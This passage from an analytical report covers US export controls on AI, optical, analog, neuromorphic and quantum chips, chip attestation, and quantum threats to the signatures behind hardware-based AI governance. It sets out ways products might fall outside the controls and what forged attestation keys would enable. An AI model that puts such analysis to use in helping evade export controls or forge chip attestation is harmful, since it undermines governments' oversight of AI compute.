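Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between the two policies. If controls encourage self-reliance, as some argue, China's production could grow fast under strict enforcement and slowly under deals. The table shows that the United States would then end with the same fivefold lead under either policy. If China's growth did not depend on US policy, strict enforcement would leave the United States further ahead.

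Alternative chips could do little to change these numbers. Tiger Brokers cites a forecast that Chinese sales of optical computing products will reach 1.46 billion yuan in 2030. If sales grow steadily until then, they will total about 3.1 billion yuan ($450 million) from 2025 to 2030, enough to buy about 17,000 H100s at $26,000 each.

Suppose the United States in 2030 has ten sites as large as the one Meta plans for 2028, together equal to 37 million H100s, a deliberately low figure. A 17-fold lead would leave China with the equivalent of 2.2 million. If optical chips did ten times as much work per dollar as an H100, they would add the equivalent of about 173,000, and the American lead would fall to a little under 16-fold. With a fivefold lead, the effect would be barely noticeable, and a larger American total would make it smaller.

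The forecast could be wrong, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for optical chips to cut a 17-fold lead to fivefold. China would need about 7.4 million H100s' worth of computing power, 5.2 million more than it would otherwise have. That extra 5.2 million is about 30 times what the optical chips would add, even with the generous tenfold advantage. Analog and neuromorphic chips are no closer to volume production, so they are unlikely to fill the gap by 2030. Conventional Chinese chips are much more likely to.

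Optical links could make more difference, because they reduce the time conventional chips spend waiting for data. Lightelligence says that China's difficulties in making advanced chips make its switch to optical links more urgent. It also says that its switching system increases the share of a GPU cluster's peak speed used for useful work by more than 50%. If every Chinese AI chip gained 50% and American ones gained nothing, a 17-fold American lead in installed chips would become about an 11-fold lead in useful work.

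But American companies will gain too, partly by buying from China. The Standard's *Zhongji Innolights H1 2026 net profit surges 24 times* (2026) reports that Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese maker of optical transceivers for data centres, had revenue of 41.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, about 95% of it from overseas. The total was about 2,200 times what Lightelligence earned from optical computing.

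## Which of these machines do export controls cover?

Whether US export controls cover an AI chip depends mainly on how fast it multiplies. The government designed that test around GPUs, and it gives odd results for chips that compute with light, spikes or noise. Much older rules cover optical and neural computers by name, and rules from 2024 cover quantum computers.

### Total processing performance

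The US Commerce Department's Commerce Control List catalogues goods that may need an export licence, and entry 3A090 covers AI chips. The original entry, from October 2022, was based partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, and Nvidia got round it by selling GPUs with slower links in China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, replaced the original test with a simpler one. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could understand the rules, and the bureau simplified the calculation although it disagreed.

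The thresholds have barely mattered to anyone but GPU makers so far. They depend on two numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The same figures appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the whole entry. The thresholds for 3A090.a were still in force in August 2026, according to *The Commerce Control List* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A November 2026 rule changed which sales need a licence, but its summary includes no change to the thresholds.

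TPP is 2 × trillions of MACs per second × bit length. A 64 × 64 optical array does 4,096 MACs per pass, or about 4.1 trillion a second at a billion passes a second. With 8-bit numbers, its TPP is 2 × 4.1 × 8, or about 66. The main threshold is about 73 times that.

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry usually counts a MAC as two operations, so a datasheet speed can usually be multiplied by the bit length without doubling it. Neurophos's target of 470 petaFLOPS at 4 bits gives a TPP of 470,000 × 4, or 1.88 million, about 390 times the threshold. At 16 bits, the company's figures imply a TPP of only about 3,200 per processor. The bureau uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP and assumes the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so an optimistic claim can put a chip under control.

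The table applies the formula to other machines from earlier sections.

| Machine | Speed used | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2, one chip | at most 34 trillion 8-bit operations a second, from Hala Point's power and efficiency | at most 270 |
| EnCharge EN100 | 200 trillion operations a second, if they are 8-bit | 1,600 |
| IBM NorthPole | about 400 trillion 4-bit operations a second | 1,600 |
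| Extropic Z1 | 216 trillion connection updates a second, if each is a 4-bit MAC | 1,700 |
| Lightmatter processor | 65.5 trillion MACs a second at 16 bits | 2,100 |
| Nvidia H100 | 835 trillion 16-bit FLOPs a second | 13,400 |

Two of these chips, the EN100 and NorthPole, are probably exempt even though they are at the 1,600 TPP threshold. The EN100 is a laptop module, and 3A090 excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. NorthPole has an area of about 800 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2. The entry covers a chip with NorthPole's TPP only if its density is at least 3.2.

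### Analog cores, spikes and random bits

Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach the thresholds. A crossbar or a mesh of interferometers is not digital. On a narrow reading, its multiply-accumulate operations don't count toward the thresholds, and a photonic processor needs a licence only if its digital control chips reach them by themselves.

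On a broad reading, a chip needs only one digital processing unit to fall within the controls' scope, and nearly every analog chip has one to run its data converters. Its analog multiply-accumulate operations would then count in full toward total processing performance (TPP), because the Bureau of Industry and Security defines TPP as a total over all the processing units on the circuit and does not limit it to digital ones.

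The broad reading looks closer to what the bureau intends. Its examples of covered chips include neural processors, in-memory processors and co-processors, and for more examples it refers to another list that includes optical integrated circuits. These examples aren't conclusive, because many in-memory processors are digital and an optical integrated circuit doesn't necessarily have a digital processing unit. A company that wants certainty can ask the bureau to classify its chip.

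Microsoft's optical computer is harder to classify because it consists of LEDs, pixel panels and detectors on separate boards, so it may not be an integrated circuit. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards only if they contain chips that meet the 3A090 limits.

Bit length is also hard to define for a crossbar. The bureau defines it as the length of the longer input to the multiplication, but a crossbar multiplies a voltage by a conductance, and neither has a length in bits. The obvious substitute, the resolution of the converter that produces the voltage, could overstate TPP. IBM and Micron's flash cells hold weights with errors equivalent to 3 or 4 bits of precision, so if their inputs came through 8-bit converters, the chip's TPP would be at least twice the value implied by its real precision.

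Whether the entry applies to Lightmatter's processor depends on which bit length is counted. Its number format has 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,100. The optical computation inside the cores uses shorter numbers, and at 8 bits the TPP would be about 1,050, below every threshold. The processor reaches the 1,600 threshold only if its numbers count as 13 bits or longer.

TPP can overstate the useful speed of chips that split numbers into single bits. Suppose a chip does 1,000 trillion one-bit MACs a second, for a TPP of 2,000. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16 one-bit MACs, so the chip does 62.5 trillion 4-bit MACs a second, for a TPP of 500 at that length. The bureau would use the 2,000 figure, although few developers would run a language model with both inputs and weights cut to one bit.

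Spiking chips may not multiply. The bureau defines a MAC as D = A × B + C, while a basic spiking neuron just adds a weight when a spike arrives. Under a literal reading of that definition, the chip's TPP is zero. A spike could instead count as a one-bit input multiplied by an 8-bit weight, which makes the bit length 8. Counting this way would overstate the chip's usefulness, because a spiking network may need five time steps to send a number that fits in 3 bits. The peak rate also assumes that every neuron fires at every step.

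The ambiguity about spikes has little effect for now, since even the generous count leaves a Loihi 2 chip far below a TPP of 1,600. How operations are counted matters more for noise-based chips. If every connection update in Extropic's Z1 counts as a 4-bit MAC, the chip has about an eighth of an H100's TPP, though it draws under a watt and can't run the models that an H100 runs. If producing a random bit doesn't count as multiplication, the Z1's TPP is zero.

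### Density when most of the chip doesn't count

Performance density is TPP divided by chip area, and it is meant to catch small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful machine. The bureau counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface. Foundries generally adopted these at around 16 nm. Older processes are planar, as are those that make most optical parts.

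Lightmatter's four photonic cores measure about 349 square millimetres each, or 1,400 in total, but only the area of the 12 nm control chips counts. At a TPP of 2,100, the processor falls under 3A090.a if its control chips total less than about 354 square millimetres, and under 3A090.b if they total between 354 and 655. Above 655, 3A090 doesn't apply.

This gives designers a strange incentive to waste chip area. An optical core with a TPP of 1,600 and 100 square millimetres of modern control logic has a density of 16, about the same as an H100. Enlarging the logic to 600 square millimetres would cut the density to 2.7 and take the product off the list.

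A chip with no modern logic has a counted area of zero, and the entry has no rule for calculating its density, which would mean dividing by zero. If the density is treated as infinite, the chip needs a licence from a TPP of 1,600. If it is treated as undefined, the threshold is 4,800. Many analog and photonic chips use old processes, so a larger version of one of them could have a TPP between these thresholds, where it is unclear whether it needs a licence.

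### Older entries for optical, neural and superconducting machines

Entry 4A004 has no minimum speed, so none of this arithmetic applies to it. It covers "neural computers", "optical computers" and a special kind of systolic array. These categories come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on which sensitive goods to control, and have been on its list since the 1990s. The British, European and American lists all include them.

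Export controls define these machines more narrowly than their names suggest. An optical computer must use light to represent data, and its logic elements must be "based on directly coupled optical devices". The all-optical switches that Bell Labs built in 1990 fit this definition well. Today's photonic processors fit it less clearly. Light passes directly from one interferometer to the next inside a mesh, but detectors convert the result to electricity before the nonlinear step, so an official could reasonably decide either way.

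Under 4A004, a neural computer must imitate neurons, and its hardware must be able to change the strength and number of its connections in response to earlier data. This means the chip itself must learn, which excludes IBM's analog chips, which run networks trained elsewhere, and GPUs, where software does the learning. Loihi 2 is a better candidate because it can adjust weights on the chip. The connections in Cortical Labs' CL1 change with experience, but it is debatable whether living neurons imitate neurons. Google's TPUs are systolic arrays, but 4A004 doesn't cover them because its definition of a systolic array computer requires the user to control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates.

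Exporters can avoid needing a licence more easily under 4A004 than under 3A090. Base, an online reference to the control list, shows exceptions to 4A004 for low-value shipments and for shipments to a group of approved countries that excludes China.

Entry 3A001, a long list of electronic parts, reaches several of the alternative machines through their components:

- **Superconducting logic.** The entry covers digital circuits with superconducting gates if a gate's delay multiplied by its power is below 10⁻¹⁴ joules. One Josephson junction uses about 2×10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch, so practically any modern superconducting processor qualifies.
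- **Optical chips.** The entry covers optical circuits for signal processing that contain a laser, a light detector and waveguides. A chip that takes its light from a separate laser, as many silicon photonic chips do, is outside this part.
- **Modulators.** Since 2020 the entry has also covered certain devices that imprint analog signals on light, as the Federal Register (2020) records. The limits start at 10 GHz, well above the speed of Lightmatter's cores but below the 56 GHz that Neurophos plans.
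- **Data converters.** An 8-bit analog-to-digital converter falls under the entry above 1.3 billion samples a second, and so does a chip that contains one and processes its output. For ordinary chips with many converters, only the fastest single one matters.

The converter limits would cover some photonic processors and not others, for reasons unrelated to AI. They cover a chip with one 8-bit converter running at 2 GHz, but not a chip with a thousand 8-bit converters running at 1 GHz. They don't cover converters below 8 bits, whatever their speed, so the 4-bit arithmetic that suits optical chips also helps keep them outside this control.

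The entry also covers static memory (SRAM) and several other types of chip rated to work below −55°C. Imec plans to place ordinary memory beside superconducting logic at 77 kelvin (−196°C), so it could need a licence if the memory is SRAM. That paragraph of the entry does not list DRAM.

Adjusted peak performance, the export measure that came before TPP, applies to digital computers and counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. Nearly every machine in this report's comparison, from crossbars to photonic meshes, scores zero because it can't handle such numbers.

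### The control on memory

Export controls on memory can stop a photonic processor even if its optics don't count. A December 2024 rule added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes this as closing potential loopholes. The control, now 3A090.c, covers memory delivering more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package.

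All modern HBM is well over the limit of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Each of an H100's five stacks delivers about 670 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or 5.6 per square millimetre. EnCharge's module reads its ordinary memory at 68 gigabytes a second, so that memory would have to fit in 34 square millimetres to reach the limit.

The HBM control doesn't apply to memory packaged with a processor if the product's main function is processing, so whether a finished accelerator needs a licence depends only on its own speed. A Chinese company building a processor like the one Neurophos plans would have to buy about 22 loose stacks of HBM for each processor, and every stack would need a licence however the bureau counted the optics. Analog flash and on-chip memory designs avoid this control, but they need the extra silicon described earlier.

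Memory speed also affects which chips the United States may approve for export to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Eligible chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and read from DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

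The second limit applies only to DRAM bandwidth, so it doesn't cover chips that store weights in another kind of memory. Groq's latest chip reads its on-chip memory at 150,000 gigabytes a second, 23 times the limit, but that memory is SRAM. Analog flash isn't DRAM either. The most important number in the January rule therefore doesn't apply to in-memory chips.

Other conditions would still restrain a startup with an unusual chip. The product must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China can be at most half of shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test samples to confirm the TPP and memory speed. For an analog chip, the laboratory would first have to decide how many bits of precision to assign to its operations.

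### Foundries and rented computing

A foundry often can't tell what a customer's chip will do. Under the January 2025 rule, it must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. An approved designer can rebut this presumption by stating the chip's total processing performance and performance density. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can rebut it by showing that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

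This test doesn't depend on how a chip computes, which makes it harder for unusual designs to escape the controls. Lightmatter's processor has 50 billion transistors and no HBM, so a similar product from an unapproved designer would fail the transistor test even in 2029. The designer could not avoid the presumption by arguing that an optical core isn't digital. A 40 nm or 65 nm analog chip with planar transistors doesn't trigger the presumption.

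The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, tightens this further. It removes some ways to rebut the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those countries because chips sent there could end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the new country requirement if the exporter files reports. A photonics startup in Singapore with no American parent could therefore find it harder to get a 12 nm control chip made, even for a product whose TPP is well below the limits.

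The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they can't buy. Exporters now need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm summary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, including linked data centres that share work as one system. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, and gives data centres that already serve companies from the embargoed countries 90 days to get a licence.

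About 900 H100s have a combined TPP of 12 million. Seven Neurophos processors would exceed that total if they met the company's target figures. Reaching it would take about 5,700 Lightmatter processors at 16 bits, or 183,000 of the 64 × 64 optical arrays.

Those comparisons assume the optical chips count. The licence requirement applies to chips and computers under 3A090 and 4A090, except HBM, and to related items that meet the same limits. A data centre filled with machines outside those entries could rent any amount of computing power to a Chinese company without triggering the requirement. No such data centre exists, so the gap is theoretical today, but it would become real if a company built an analog or photonic product that ran large models and whose TPP was unclear.

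### The quantum thresholds

Quantum computers do no MACs, so they need a separate entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) created that entry, 4A906, in September 2024. Whether it covers a machine depends on how many physical qubits the machine can fully control and connect, and on the error rate of its C-NOT gate, a basic two-qubit operation. The first two columns below give the limits, as listed in Base's *ECCN 4A906*. The last column, calculated from those limits, gives the expected number of errors if the smallest machine in each row, at the highest error rate allowed, runs one round of operations that pairs up all its qubits.

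| Physical qubits | Highest error rate covered | Expected errors per round |
|---|---|---|
| 34–99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100–199 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 200–349 | 2 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 350–499 | 3 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 500–699 | 4 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 700–1,099 | 5 in 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 1,100–1,999 | 6 in 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 or more | any | no limit |

At these limits, machines in the lower half of the table would average one or more errors per round. These machines are useful only with error correction, which in the leading schemes needs physical error rates below about 1 in 100. All the numerical error limits in the table are below that, so they are plausibly meant to cover machines that could support logical qubits. The last row doesn't fit this explanation, because it covers a machine with 2,000 qubits even if its operations fail half the time.

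The best machines of late 2026 appear to fall just outside the table. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 8 in 10,000, which is eight times the limit for its row. With two more qubits, it would move to the next row and need a licence. Google's Willow, with 105 qubits, and IBM's Boston, with 156, would be covered only if their error rates were at most 1 in 1,000. The IBM chip that produced the 64-qubit samples described earlier has an error rate of about 2 in 1,000, and Willow's benchmark result implies a similar rate. IBM's planned 520-qubit chips would be covered at that rate, because the limit for their size is 4 in 1,000.

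The rule also covers parts. Entry 3A901 includes CMOS chips designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below and extremely low-noise amplifiers for reading qubits. Entry 3A904 covers refrigerators that remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours, and a type of two-stage cooler that removes at least 1.5 watts at 4.2 kelvin.

Some of those parts are useful for superconducting AI chips too. Niobium logic isn't CMOS, but a CMOS chip running next to it at 4 kelvin would need a licence regardless of its speed. The entry would also cover some of the small coolers a laboratory would use, but not the large helium plants a superconducting data centre would need, because the plants work on a different principle.

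### Allied lists, and the case against early controls

The US quantum entry requires a licence for exports to every country, with an exception for those that have adopted equivalent controls. For other sales, officials presume approval for close partners and denial for countries such as China and Russia, and decide the rest case by case. Britain, France, Spain and Canada adopted similar quantum controls before the United States did. The European Union added quantum computers, along with their cooling equipment and electronics, to its common export control list in late 2025.

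These governments coordinated outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had not adopted the controls. The Arrangement requires unanimous agreement, and Russia is a member. Quantum controls therefore have broader international support than the TPP limits, an American measure that reaches foreign factories mainly through their use of American technology.

Critics object that governments are restricting machines that can't yet do anything dangerous. The smallest machine in the table, with 34 qubits, supports this criticism. Simulating 34 qubits exactly requires storing 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, amplitudes. At 16 bytes each, they take up 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single Nvidia Rubin GPU. Even a perfect 34-qubit computer could therefore do little that a GPU couldn't. The governments that adopted the table in 2024 did not publish their reasons for its numbers, so outsiders can't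 check whether 34 had some other justification.

The controls also burden research, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States counts as an export, and quantum laboratories employ many foreign scientists. The bureau eased this burden with a general licence that lets people from countries such as China work with quantum technology and software, subject to annual reports. It also asked for comments on the effects of later removing that licence. Chinese suppliers may have benefited from the controls, which gave them customers they had lacked.

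Governments have reason to impose controls early because they can't recall a machine once it has been sold. The bureau similarly defended its abrupt chip controls in 2023, saying that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. Early controls also cost less in lost sales, because few customers want quantum computers yet. This is a good argument for the middle rows of the table, where machines are close to supporting error correction, but a much weaker one for the first row and for the last row, which ignores quality.

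The outcome of this dispute matters little for AI, because no known quantum algorithm would train or run a language model faster than GPUs do. Code-breaking gives governments a much stronger reason to control these machines.

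## Can quantum computers break the cryptography that secures AI chips?

No quantum computer today can break the cryptography that secures AI chips, but a large error-corrected one could. The chips prove their identity with the same kind of cryptography that protects websites, and many proposals for governing AI through its hardware also rely on it.

### How a chip proves what it is

Attestation relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For an AI chip it works roughly like this:

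1. At the factory, the maker burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses, which it can write only once. It also signs a certificate saying that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can alter checks the maker's signature on the firmware, the chip's built-in software. The chip records a fingerprint (a hash) of what it loads.
3. A verifier, such as a customer or a regulator, sends the chip a random number, so that the chip can't replay an old answer.
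4. The chip signs a report containing that number, the fingerprints and its settings.
5. The verifier checks the report against the certificate, the certificate against the maker's public key, and the fingerprints against a list of approved software.

Nvidia's H100 signs its reports with ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, using the 384-bit curve P-384. The H100 works alongside an ordinary server processor, which sends its own report. AMD's processors also use P-384, while Intel's use the smaller P-256.

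Three governance proposals either add to the chip's signed report or send a signed message to the chip instead. In a location check, a trusted server times the chip's signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 4-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 400 kilometres of the server. In a usage report, the chip signs a count of the operations it has done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that H100s already count FLOPs, but that firmware can access the counters, which Nvidia designed for debugging.

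With on-chip licences, a regulator signs each licence and the chip checks the signature. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which lets the chip work only with a valid licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100. They check licences with ECDSA, using a public key in mask ROM, a type of memory whose contents are fixed when the chip is made. Nobody has built a working prototype.

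### Why Shor's algorithm works

RSA, the oldest widely used signature scheme, depends on the difficulty of factoring. For example, with the number 33, which is 3 × 11, a signer whose private exponent is 7 signs the message 2 by calculating 2⁷ = 128 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 29. To check the signature, anyone can cube 29 and take the remainder, which gives 2 again. Anyone who knows the factors 3 and 11 can easily calculate the private exponent, so the scheme is safe only while nobody else can find them. Real keys use numbers of 2,048 bits or more.

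In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers by finding the period of a repeating sequence. To factor 33, for example, one can divide successive powers of 5 by 33. The remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 10. The remainder halfway through the period, the fifth, is 23. The numbers on either side of it, 22 and 24, share the factors 11 and 3 with 33.

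For a 2,048-bit number, the list is far too long for any ordinary computer to write out. A quantum computer can put all the exponents into superposition and calculate the remainders together. It can then apply a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except at values that reveal the period. The input is only a few hundred bytes, so it is easy to load.

Elliptic-curve cryptography has a similar weakness. The public key is a point Q, made by adding together k copies of a fixed point P, where k is the private key. The sum aP + bQ stays the same if a rises by k and b falls by 1, so finding that repetition reveals k.

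### How large a machine it would take

Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney cut that estimate to under a million in May 2025. Several 2026 papers gave even lower estimates, including *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues), from Google and its partners, and *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest figure for RSA. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, a French company that develops cat qubits.

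| Date and assumed hardware | RSA-2048 | 256-bit elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, superconducting | under 1 million qubits, under a week | not estimated |
| March 2026, superconducting | not estimated | under 500,000 qubits, minutes |
| March 2026, neutral atoms | 67,000–102,000 qubits | 19,000–26,000 qubits |
| October 2026, cat qubits | 22,593 qubits, 3.14 days | about 29,600 qubits, 1 hour |

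The rows assume different hardware, so the fall from a million qubits to 23,000 isn't all progress. Cat qubits suppress bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, and the October estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without one, far longer than anyone has measured. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that about 45,000 qubits would be needed if the interval were only an hour.

Shor's algorithm is better established than the hardware needed to run it. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a circuit with about 6,200 logical qubits and 8.1 billion of the most resource-intensive operations would factor an RSA-2048 key with a probability of at least two-thirds. Google's Willow chip, with 105 physical qubits, performed 216 operations in the benchmark described earlier. Current hardware is still far from able to run the circuit in the proof,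 and forecasts of when that will change vary widely.

Better mathematics can shorten that distance without new hardware. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers, and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. Within three months, other researchers had openly published a construction that needs comparable resources, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

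The P-384 keys in AI chips would resist quantum attack only slightly longer than 256-bit keys. The number of time-consuming operations grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so breaking P-384 takes about 3.5 times as many as breaking P-256. It also takes about 1.5 times as many logical qubits. A machine that broke P-256 in an hour would probably need three to four hours for P-384.

### Stolen secrets and forged signatures

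An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once it has a quantum computer, which threatens secrets that must be kept for a long time. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, points out that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. Model weights lose value much faster. A model that leads the field in 2027 is unlikely to be worth stealing in 2037, although users' conversations with it might be.

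Forging a signature is useful only while someone still relies on the key. A quantum computer built in 2035 could not have fooled a verifier who checked a chip's report in 2027. However, stored reports would then lose their value as evidence, because a forger could produce a fake one dated 2027. A treaty that relied on archived usage reports would need independent timestamps.

The damage from a forgery depends on the key.

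| Key that the forger breaks | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| One chip's own key | Posing as that chip |
| The maker's certificate key | Inventing any number of chips that look genuine |
| The firmware-signing key | Running altered firmware on real chips, including false usage counters |
| A regulator's licence key | Licensing every chip that trusts the key |

Using a quantum computer to break a single chip's key may not be worthwhile. In *What do we do with keys?*, security developer Garrett (2026) guesses that physically extracting a key from a TPM, the security chip in many computers, costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. Keys shared by a whole generation of chips are much better targets, since a single success applies to all of them.

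Forged attestation also endangers model weights. A developer that rents computers can encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only to a chip that attests to running approved software. If an attacker can forge the attestation, the developer will send the key to the attacker.

### Why old chips are hard to fix

A chip's fuses, mask ROM and the start-up program that checks its firmware are part of the silicon, so they are harder to replace than a website's key, which can be changed in minutes. Some chips have spare fuses for a replacement key, but usually only for the algorithm that the start-up program already supports.

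A firmware update could fix part of the problem by creating a post-quantum key and signing it with the old key. This has to happen before anyone can forge the old key's signatures, because afterwards a verifier couldn't tell a real signature from a forged one. But the start-up program would still check firmware using the old signature scheme, so a forger could load altered firmware and steal the new key too.

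The NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that firmware signatures and the hardware that anchors them may be impossible to update after purchase. It told operators of sensitive government systems to plan to replace equipment. An AI chip bought in 2027 could easily still be running in 2032.

### The move to post-quantum signatures

Post-quantum schemes run on ordinary chips but rely on problems that Shor's algorithm doesn't solve. NIST, the US standards agency, published three standards in 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The first two rely on the difficulty of finding the point nearest to a given position in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions.

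Encryption moved to post-quantum algorithms first because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. Most web browsers and servers now support ML-KEM, but fewer systems have adopted post-quantum signatures, according to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. This order is unhelpful for AI chips because attestation and licences depend on signatures.

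A US executive order from June 2026 requires the most important government systems to switch to quantum-resistant key agreement by 2030 and signatures by 2031, with everything finished by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA's rules for national security systems set an earlier deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). These rules don't bind private data centres, but chip makers that want government customers will have to follow them.

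Post-quantum signatures are also larger. A P-384 signature and public key together take 192 bytes, while those for the version of ML-DSA that the NSA requires take 7,219. Holding those 7,219 bytes in on-chip memory, at six transistors per bit, would use about 350,000 transistors, almost nine times the budget of one of the small licence blocks. A designer could share one verifier among many blocks, but that would remove some of the redundancy that makes the design hard to disable.

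Even so, building a new licensing system on ECDSA would make little sense. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls and another 4 years to deploy them widely. If work started now, wide deployment would come between 2032 and 2034, after the government's deadline for abandoning such signatures.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Post-quantum schemes could also have weaknesses. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published lattice results that one of its internal models had found. The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, whose internal patterns keep keys short. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use lattices of this kind.

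The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially. As an illustration, an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs 2⁶⁴ steps at n = 256 and 2⁸¹ at n = 512, while one that takes 2^(n/2) steps goes from 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶. Increasing n would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had thought. But the standards keep n at 256 and add security by using more components, and the new attack's running time rises steeply with the number of components.

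The attack is useless against keys of the size people use. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Breaking RSA-2048 takes fewer than 2³³ of the most demanding operations. The panel expects the attack to improve, but recommends continuing the move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA because delay would leave people relying on systems that are much easier to break. It also advises choosing the highest security level that an application can support.

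Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, and some of its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which need longer keys. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results, remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to switch to them faster.

Separate findings may matter sooner. US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) observes that NIST's statement names no algorithms and doesn't seem to address these disclosures.

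In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. The NSA told operators to look for uses of elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but accepted P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. Garrett finds support for Valsorda's inference in Chrome's plans to stop trusting P-256 at the higher levels of website certificates while still accepting 2,048-bit RSA there. The agencies haven't confirmed the inference, and the NSA might simply prefer larger keys.

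If Valsorda is right, the H100's reports, which are signed with P-384, are safe for now, but those from the Intel processors beside some of these GPUs, which are signed with P-256, may not be. An attacker who could forge the processor's report might not need to forge the GPU's.

### What would hold if a scheme fell

Hybrid schemes are the simplest safeguard. A chip that signs with both ECDSA and ML-DSA stays secure unless an attacker breaks both, and many web connections already combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. It also wants operators to be able to replace a scheme quickly, which requires a chip to have spare memory and a start-up program that can check more than one kind of signature.

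Hash-based signatures suit firmware well, because a maker signs it rarely and can tolerate signatures of several thousand bytes. They would remain secure even if both elliptic-curve and lattice cryptography were broken. They suit attestation less well, since a chip may have to sign reports constantly and some schemes become insecure if a signer ever reuses a one-time key.

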